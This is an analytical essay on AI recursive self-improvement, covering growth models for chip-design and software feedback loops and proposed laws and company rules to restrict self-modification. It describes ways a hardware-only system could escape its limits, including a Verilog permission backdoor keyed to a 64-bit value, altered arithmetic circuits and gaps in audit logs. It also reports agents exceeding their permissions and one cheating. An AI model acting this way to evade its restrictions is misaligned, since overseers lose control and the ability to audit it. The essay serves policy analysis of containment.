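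The benefit of longer reasoning depends on having a way to recognise a good answer. Suppose a model designs a working circuit in one attempt out of 100, and a simulator can tell which circuits work. With 500 independent attempts, the model has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if it never designs a working circuit because its training left out a necessary idea, more attempts will not help, and neither will extra copies of the model, which have the same gaps in their knowledge.

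Researchers disagree about how far running more copies of a system can make up for ability it lacks. Ord (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026) points out that several recent models of runaway AI progress describe growth in efficiency but not in intelligence. He suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for the result. A system that could not change its own model could produce only this kind of explosion.

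Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that it would get very far. The standard growth model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing, and AI can do only a share α of them. People do the rest, and they eventually hold everything up. Even with unlimited computing power, research output cannot exceed what the people would achieve alone by more than a factor of

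$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. The ceiling is then about 6 times human output if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent.

Tadepalli's model covers AI research with a fixed stock of chips, so applying it to chip design is an extrapolation, and σ may well be different there. But the problem is particularly serious for a fixed-model system, which has few ways to raise α. Longer reasoning may let it do some new tasks, and people may supply better tools. If the system can already do every task in chip research, the ceiling disappears. An AGI that can do only most of them would still be limited by how fast people do the rest.

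### The same training code on better chips

A retrained system can also gain new abilities, because models trained with more computing power have usually been more capable. Retraining creates a successor, however, and leaves the original system unchanged. For the successor to be more capable, the owner has to let some settings change, such as the size of the model. If those are frozen along with the code, better chips will only produce the same model sooner and more cheaply.

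*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), offers a rough way to translate computing power into ability. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, has brought a jump in ability about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, a hundredfold improvement in chips would produce two thirds of such a jump, and a millionfold improvement would produce two jumps.

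A system with a frozen training method might not be able to make full use of better chips. Developers normally divide extra computing about evenly between a larger model and more data, so a millionfold increase in computing would call for a model about 1,000 times larger and about 1,000 times as much data. There may not be enough good text, and the old training method may have no way to produce more.

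Algorithms may also need to improve before extra computing pays off fully. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

If *A* and *T* are both 10, *C* is 100. If *T* then rises to 1,000 while the algorithms stay the same, *C* rises to 10,000. If the algorithms also improve, so that *A* is 1,000, *C* reaches 1,000,000. The real relationship is surely milder, but the formula reflects evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones.

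Some abilities may be out of reach for a given training method, however much computing power it uses. Ord notes that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In subjects without such checks, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power.

### Estimates for the chip-technology loop

Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this as an example of feedback from before AI research. In the chip-technology loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, AI instead does all the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. The resulting chips run more or better AI, which designs the next chips. Robots that build and run factories belong to a separate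 loop.

The Forethought estimates compare this loop with the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training:

| | Software loop | Chip-technology loop |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output per doubling of research | About 1.2 | About 5 |
| Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | About 50% | About 65% |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 12 to 13 | About 6 |
| Main delay | About 3 months to train a model | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips |

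The 5 means that each time the total hardware research ever done has doubled, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about five times. Economists call this number the returns to research, or *r*. If *r* is above 1 and the output goes back into research, each doubling comes sooner than the last. A high *r* is consistent with chip companies needing more and more researchers to keep up their rate of progress, because chips improved much faster than research grew.

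Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, adjust *r* for AI. Past hardware research used equipment and materials as well as human thinking. If thinking made up 60 per cent of the inputs, *r* for thinking alone is about 3, which is the relevant figure for a fixed-model system. Better chips also allow more capable models to be trained, which roughly doubles *r* to 6 for a retrained system. They then reduce the 6 to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. The same proportional cut would leave a fixed-model system with about 2.

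These numbers are uncertain. The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the historical record comes from an industry that spent more and more on factories while its research advanced, so a system that contributed only designs might do worse. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note. They give the chip-technology loop only a 65 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration, which is modest given that they put *r* comfortably above 1, and even that estimate excludes regulation and other human obstacles.

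Their estimate for software is no more certain, though Tadepalli's is similar. He estimates the returns to efficiency research at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and a self-sustaining software acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations.

Davidson and colleagues expect only about two of the six factors of ten in possible improvement to come from the present kind of chip. The other four would require technology close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase a bit of information. So a system restricted to today's manufacturing methods would run out of improvements after about seven doublings.

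### How fast the loop could run

A simple model shows how *r* and the delays interact. Let *A* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the total amount of chip research done so far. Suppose that

$$A = R^{\,r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kA$$

The second equation says that AI does all the research, so twice as much computing power produces twice as much research per month. The constant *k* sets the starting speed. Since *R* equals *A*<sup>1/*r*</sup>, the two equations together give the growth rate of *A*:

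$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,r\,A^{\,1-1/r}$$

Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>1−1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>−(1−1/*r*)</sup> times as long as the previous one.

Suppose that *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the second takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. Twenty doublings, which make the chips about a million times better, take 41 months. If *r* is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so five doublings take 31 years and twenty take about a million.

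In the r = 2 case, the twentieth doubling would take about half a day, which no chip factory could manage. It is more realistic to set a minimum time for each doubling:

| Returns to research (*r*) | Shortest possible doubling | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limit | 41 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 129 months |
| 5 | No limit | 28 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 127 months |

Without a minimum time per doubling, raising *r* from 2 to 5 cuts the total time by almost a third. With a six-month minimum, the same increase saves less than two months. So as long as *r* is well above 1, the time it takes to make and install chips matters far more than the exact returns to research. A 12-month minimum would remove the acceleration, and the twenty doublings would take 20 years.

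At the historical rate of about 1.5 times a year, a millionfold gain in computing power per dollar takes 34 years, so even 20 years would be fast by comparison.

Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI uses, described a more extreme version of this loop in 1985. As Ord retells it, AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long, and growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff's loop corresponds to an infinite *r* because it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, although later doublings have actually needed much more.

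Ord shows that growth to infinity is impossible if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that, when research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit. But a minimum cycle time doesn't set a minimum doubling time. If a new generation of chips takes six months and is four times as good as the last, the doubling time is three months. My six-month minimum per doubling therefore assumes that generations don't bring ever larger improvements.

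### When better chips lead to more research

The growth rule assumes that research rises in proportion to computing power. Suppose instead that doubling computing power multiplies research effort by only 2<sup>*e*</sup>, because people or laboratory equipment hold it back. The loop then accelerates only if *r* × *e* is greater than 1. For the chip-technology loop, with an *r* of 3, *e* has to exceed one third, while for the software loop, with an *r* of 1.2, it has to exceed 0.83. The chip-technology loop can therefore keep accelerating when research is held back much more, even though each cycle takes longer.

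Cunningham and colleagues give a condition of the same form for the software loop:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. It is set to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The last term, how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, is estimated at 6.5. The middle term is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and it must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1. This means a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent.

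They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point, based on spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but also expect the gain per point to be rising. In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

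The paper leaves a separate hardware research sector for future work. However, it treats computing power and algorithmic efficiency as interchangeable sources of capability, so the same calculation gives a rough threshold for a retrained system. If *r* is 3 instead of 1, each point on the index would have to raise chip-research productivity by only about 5 per cent. Nobody has measured whether it does. The 9 per cent figure is for people who write AI software, and chip-design agents still do badly on Nvidia's benchmark.

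Another route is through money. Better AI earns more for its owner, who can buy more chips to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle accelerate without better algorithms. A rule that denied a system access to its own software would not affect it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both economic and technological feedback. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors. A hardware-only rule would remove the contribution from software research, which is the research AI is closest to automating.

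### What factories and suppliers add

The best argument that the restriction would matter is that chips take time to manufacture. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. More fundamental changes take longer. Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips, to take decades. The schedule for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has more than a year between the finished design and the first installation, so even a six-month doubling would require the industry to work much faster.

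Companies can shorten the wait by developing several generations of hardware at once, but then the engineers, or the AI, start designing each generation before they can benefit from the previous one.

Chip research may also be harder for AI to take over. Davidson and colleagues point out that its tasks are more varied than those in software, that experts often pass on their knowledge in person, and that many experiments need real materials. An AI laboratory can record its own programmers at work, but it can't do the same with engineers at ASML.

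A system that could redesign only its hardware would depend on other companies to make it, which gives outsiders some control. The chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. A manufacturer can refuse an order, and a government can block the export of a machine. Software improvements need no such cooperation if the owner already has enough computing power. After a chip is ordered, people also have months to examine the design before many copies exist.

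AI could shorten some of these delays. Davidson and colleagues speculate that factories might eventually double the world's computing power in days, citing fruit fly populations, which can double their total brain matter about that quickly. They acknowledge that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs. The comparison shows that physics permits fast growth, but it is of very little help in predicting how fast chip factories could grow.

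The argument from delay also concerns only speed. Forethought estimates that the chip-technology and software loops together have about a 75 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration. Without the software loop, the chance falls only to 65 per cent. Removing that loop takes away the faster of the two and about two thirds of the room for improvement, but leaves the one more likely to keep accelerating. A hardware-only system could look well contained for several years and then improve very quickly.

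### When control of the chip becomes control of the program

A more basic objection is that hardware and software may not be clearly separable. A program is a list of instructions, and the processor determines what each instruction does. A system that could freely redesign the processor could therefore change how its program behaves without editing the program.

The HC1 is the clearest case, because a system allowed to redesign that chip would also be allowed to choose new weights. Ordinary chips can contain read-only memory, whose contents the designer fixes before manufacture. A system could put an entire program in that memory, and its owner would install the program by ordering the new chips.

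The system could also change its own behaviour more subtly, by redesigning the chip's arithmetic circuits. The Qwen model that Fan and colleagues tested improved itself by raising one setting in its weights, and a chip could apply an equivalent adjustment during the calculation. The model would then behave as if its weights had been edited, even though the stored weights would be unchanged.

The processor also enforces permissions. Compare these two versions of one line in a chip's design:

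```verilog
assign may_write = has_permission;
assign may_write = has_permission | (data == 64'h9E3779B97F4A7C15);
```

The first version lets a program write to protected memory only if it has permission, while the second also allows the write whenever the data is one particular 64-bit number. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the difference, since trying every possible number at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A program with access to this back door could change its own code or weights if they were stored in the protected memory.

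When AlphaEvolve removed bits from a TPU circuit, engineers checked the result. Suppose an optimiser trimmed an adding circuit in the same way, but engineers tested it only on pairs of numbers that added up to 255 or less. Eight bits would seem enough for the sum, and the finished chip would calculate 200 + 100 as 44. An optimiser scored on speed and size will tend to find changes like this even if it isn't trying to escape its restrictions, and some of them could alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended.

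Doing this on purpose would be difficult in practice. The system would need to know which change to its arithmetic would help, and the smaller Qwen models could not work this out even with direct access to their weights. A mistake could also ruin a whole batch of chips. But a system able to redesign a leading processor might well have the necessary skill.

### Conditions for a real limit

For the restriction to hold, people would have to fix what the chip computes and let the system change only how the chip computes it. Engineers could specify every instruction, arithmetic operation and permission check, then require a formal proof that each new design matches the specification for all possible inputs. The proof would expose both the back door and the missing ninth bit. Existing tools that compare the layout with the logic design would not be enough, because both could contain the same fault.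 People would also have to deny the system access to the specification, the proof checker and any weights or programs stored in the chip.

This would rule out some useful designs. Chips often improve by adding new instructions or using less precise arithmetic, and people would have to approve each such change to the specification. People, rather than the system, would also have to write the software that makes the old model run well on the new chip.

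The owner would also have to control what runs on the new chips. A fixed model with enough free computing power and a programming tool could write new training code and train another model. It could also run a better program on top of its locked one. A slowdown that makes this impractical on today's chips might not matter on chips a thousand times as fast. Better hardware therefore makes any gap in the software restrictions more dangerous.

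If all of this held, a fixed-model system would be meaningfully limited. It could become extremely fast and cheap, which might be enough to transform the economy, but its abilities would not go beyond what its weights, tools and longer reasoning could supply. A retrained system would be less limited, because each new generation of chips could bring new abilities. Its owner would still decide when to train a successor and could test it before use.

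The chips themselves would be harder to contain. A company that limited its own system to hardware design could still speed up software self-improvement elsewhere by selling the chips to other laboratories, whose models might have no restrictions on software research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

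## Laws and company rules against self-improvement

A company that let its AI redesign only chips could lift that voluntary restriction at any time. Scientists, legislators and AI companies have proposed rules that would be harder to drop. Some of these rules concern what a system has access to, and others concern what it is capable of. A model with no access to its own weights could comply with a rule about access and still break one about capability.

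### The Beijing statement of 2024

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories of the resulting statement included the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists.

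IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The first is to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a company could not avoid the rule by having its model build a successor. Its signatories asked governments to register large training runs and to close their markets to developers from countries without matching rules. They also wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

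The day after the scientists agreed the text, they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI. But the statement is a recommendation and has never bound any company or government.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much harsher proposal in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports two definitions of the term: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

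An earlier version of the ban, which Sanders and Casar summarised three weeks before in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Under the definition that Stan reports, this part of the ban would not cover a system that was only as capable as people.

It would probably fall under the next part, which prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition, any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first of six examples, an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. Another example is a system's ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed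 by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason reads the bill as barring anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. Stan, relying on the sponsors' summary, describes the self-modification trait more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for.

The bill would also pause all work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. A cluster of 10,000 processors, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The pause would not cover some relevant systems, which may well include the Qwen model that edited its own 27 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model of that size trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

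The bill had not become law by early December. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will have more influence by then. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Democratic Speaker. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could still veto any bill that passed.

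### Casar's narrower ban

In November, the day after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told a podcast that he wanted a "skinny bill" for the new Congress because "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated". He thought some Republicans might support it.

When asked on the podcast how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger Act. That is little help, because the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, as Reason notes. In mid-November the narrower ban was still an idea for the next Congress and had no definition of its own.

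### What Microsoft and Anthropic have proposed

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models when it was published, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

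This rule applies to the model, so it works only if training makes the model follow it. It leaves the company free to decide what the model may change.

Anthropic thinks the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and expects that it would use the option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It has promised research on how to verify a pause. It also says that a credible agreement must settle what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge, but as of December 2026 it has not proposed answers, and nobody has written such an agreement.

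Companies have made related promises before. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and similar commitments from OpenAI and Meta in 2025. The sponsors complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its commitment. The usual weakness of a voluntary rule is that the company that sets the condition for a pause also decides whether it has been met.

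### Which systems the rules would catch

Three arrangements from earlier cases are a reasonable test of these laws and rules. In the first, an agent edits its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. In the second, a model writes training code for its successor and people approve the result, as at Anthropic. In the third, a model designs chips.

| Rule | Agent edits its scaffold | Model writes training code | Model designs chips |
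|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Caught if nobody approves the edits | Allowed | Allowed |
| The Act's precursor traits | Caught | Probably caught | Narrow tools probably allowed |
| Ban on RSI, if any feedback counts | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Ban on RSI, if only full autonomy counts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Microsoft's draft code | Allowed if the company permits it | Allowed if the company permits it | Allowed if the company permits it |
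| Anthropic's conditional pause | Unclear | Training of the successor stops | Probably allowed |

Casar hasn't defined the term, and the two rows for his ban show how much its scope depends on the definition. Under the broad sense, the ban would cover a lot of ordinary work at every AI company, while under Anthropic's sense, in which a system develops its successor with full autonomy, it would cover something that nobody has yet done.

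The effect of the Beijing wording depends on what counts as approval. People started each run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but software decided which edits to keep. If permission for the whole run is enough, the rule allows almost anything that a person switches on, but if each edit needs its own approval, the run could not work as designed. Anthropic's practice raises the same problem on a larger scale, since people read so little of the code that goes into a new model. Even explicit approval of each change does not ensure careful review, because a tired engineer could approve 500 changes in an afternoon.

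Under the Act, by contrast, approval would make no difference, because the traits are capacities. A laboratory could freeze a model's weights, hide its files from it, and have an engineer check every line it writes. If the model is good enough at AI research, it would still have the trait of being able to accelerate that research, so none of these restrictions would work as a defence. The trait about modifying functions is so broad that, read literally, it might cover even an office assistant that writes itself a new script for processing invoices.

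Chip design is the largest gap in these rules. A layout program such as AlphaChip neither modifies itself nor does AI research in the ordinary sense, and the Beijing rule would allow even a very capable chip-designing AI, because a new chip always needs people to order it and a factory to make it. The general models that OpenAI used on its Jalapeño chip might be illegal under the Act, but because they can write training code rather than because of their chip work. Yet Forethought estimates that the chip-technology loop is more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration by itself. If a pause covered only training, companies could also keep stockpiling better chips, and progress might jump when the pause ended.

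### Whether the Act would outlaw existing AI

Reason's main criticism is that the Act would make today's frontier models illegal. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' own statement, in their press release, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the maximum sentence is 20 years, a developer would want to know in advance whether a new coding model had the trait, and the phrase "could lead to" makes that hard to judge.

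The bill covers a capacity to automate "the process" of research or to "greatly accelerate" it, and METR's estimate for Anthropic makes the second capacity difficult to deny. A laboratory's lawyer might argue that no existing model has the first, because automating "the process" means automating all of it. Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously in August, and the models that Epoch AI tested were bad at inventing a new training method.

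The sponsors have given only a partial answer. Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He described the pause fairly, since it applies only above a computing threshold, but he didn't address the precursor traits. On those traits, the sponsors and their critics seem to agree about what current models can do, but they disagree about whether banning such models would be a mistake.

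The sponsors' early summary suggests that existing models could be kept, because the new agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" and reserve destruction for superintelligence. Removal might work for some capabilities, but it is much less plausible for AI research, since a model uses the same skills to write training code as to write a payroll program.

### Checking with signed logs

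Enforcing any of these rules would require a way to find out what a system had changed. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) proposes that a self-improving system should come with a signed log of every modification. The log would contain each intermediate version of the weights, each change the system made to its training code, and each dataset it generated or selected for its own use. Hatta defines AGI as a system capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication, so every AGI under this definition would need such a log.

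The log has to be append-only, which means that nobody can quietly alter an old entry. A simple way to achieve this is to chain the entries together:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the record of modification number *i*, and *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code that changes if the file does. The bars mean the two items are joined. Each code depends on the one before, so if a company rewrote entry 40, every later code would change and no longer match the signed copies that outsiders hold.

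This protects the entries that are in the log, but it can't show that the company logged everything. To address this, Hatta also proposes making the training reproducible. If an auditor repeats a training step from the recorded inputs, the result should match the recorded weights bit for bit. A mismatch shows that the log is incomplete or contains something false.

Computers don't normally reproduce a large model's results exactly, because small differences in how they group calculations change the rounding. Hatta describes an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a small Qwen model 1,000 times in a row, but lost about 61.5 per cent of its throughput. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34 per cent. These figures are for running a model. Hatta considers repeating the training of a frontier model too expensive to be a realistic obligation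 at 2026 prices, so he would let auditors repeat a sample of the steps.

Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification but is likely to miss a single false entry, which may hide the only modification that matters. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps and an auditor repeats 50 of them at random. If the company falsified 100 steps, the auditor has a better than 99 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 5 per cent.

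Hatta admits that a system that rewrites its own training code might produce a version that nobody can reproduce or audit. To prevent this, every modification would have to preserve the ability to check later ones. He calls this an open research problem, doubts that any existing architecture solves it, and connects it to the questions about self-reference that arise for the Gödel machine.

He also considers the objection that only rich companies could afford to comply. He proposes matching the requirements to the size of the model, beginning with small models in limited fields, and having a neutral consortium do the checking. This would protect small developers but also postpone the checks on the largest models, which are the main subject of the Act and the Beijing statement.

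The log works better for some of the three arrangements than for others. Scaffold edits are easy to record because they are short pieces of text, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers used its archive of them to catch an agent cheating. Training code is also easy to record, though expensive to rerun. Hatta would record which hardware a system was trained on, but that doesn't show whether a chip's design contains a back door. In all three arrangements, the system must be unable to access the software that writes the log, or it could delete the evidence.

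### The case for compulsory rules

The most specific argument for such rules is that waiting to make them could leave too little time for human review. Each step towards automatic improvement removes a chance for people to test a new model or refuse to train it. A government that waited for proof of danger might get it when changes were already coming faster than anyone could review them. Anthropic itself thinks slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively.

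Some people who build AI systems want a law. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These few voluntary endorsements are not enough to establish how common the worry is among their colleagues.

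In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents had exceeded their permissions, which also weakened the case for leaving access to each company's permission settings. Because agents can exceed their permissions, withholding permission is a weaker safeguard than leaving the system without any route to the thing it might change. A law could require the stronger safeguard for weights and training code, but companies would find it hard to obey because agents need access to training code to do the work that laboratories now give them.

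### Competition, lost benefits and vague terms

The main argument against the rules is that other developers would carry on. Anthropic points out that if one laboratory stopped alone, the main effect would be to change which laboratory leads, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A national law would solve part of this problem by binding every American company at once, but it would not stop foreign ones. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledges that people in the industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement.

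The Act would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. Casar also argues that companies in other industries cannot set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. This is a good reply to the idea that voluntary promises are enough, but a weaker one to the argument about other countries, which could refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

Cheating on an agreement would be tempting and hard to detect. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment that has many other purposes. The company cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. A ban on scaffold edits would be even harder for countries to verify, because an agent can make those edits on a few rented machines.

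A ban would also take away the benefits of the banned models. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, in a project meant to help defenders fix them. If the Act made it illegal to possess such a model, American defenders would lose it, while attackers abroad could keep using whatever they had. A rule that restricted only what a model may change about itself would slow the arrival of better models but leave people free to use the present ones.

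Vague definitions are the easiest of these problems to fix. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". A narrower bill could list the parts of a system that it may not alter without approval, such as weights, training code and the software that records changes, and specify who must approve changes to each. Developers could then tell whether they were complying, and inspectors would know what to check. But the bill would still allow a model to write the code and a person to approve the training run, which is how AI is now improving fastest.
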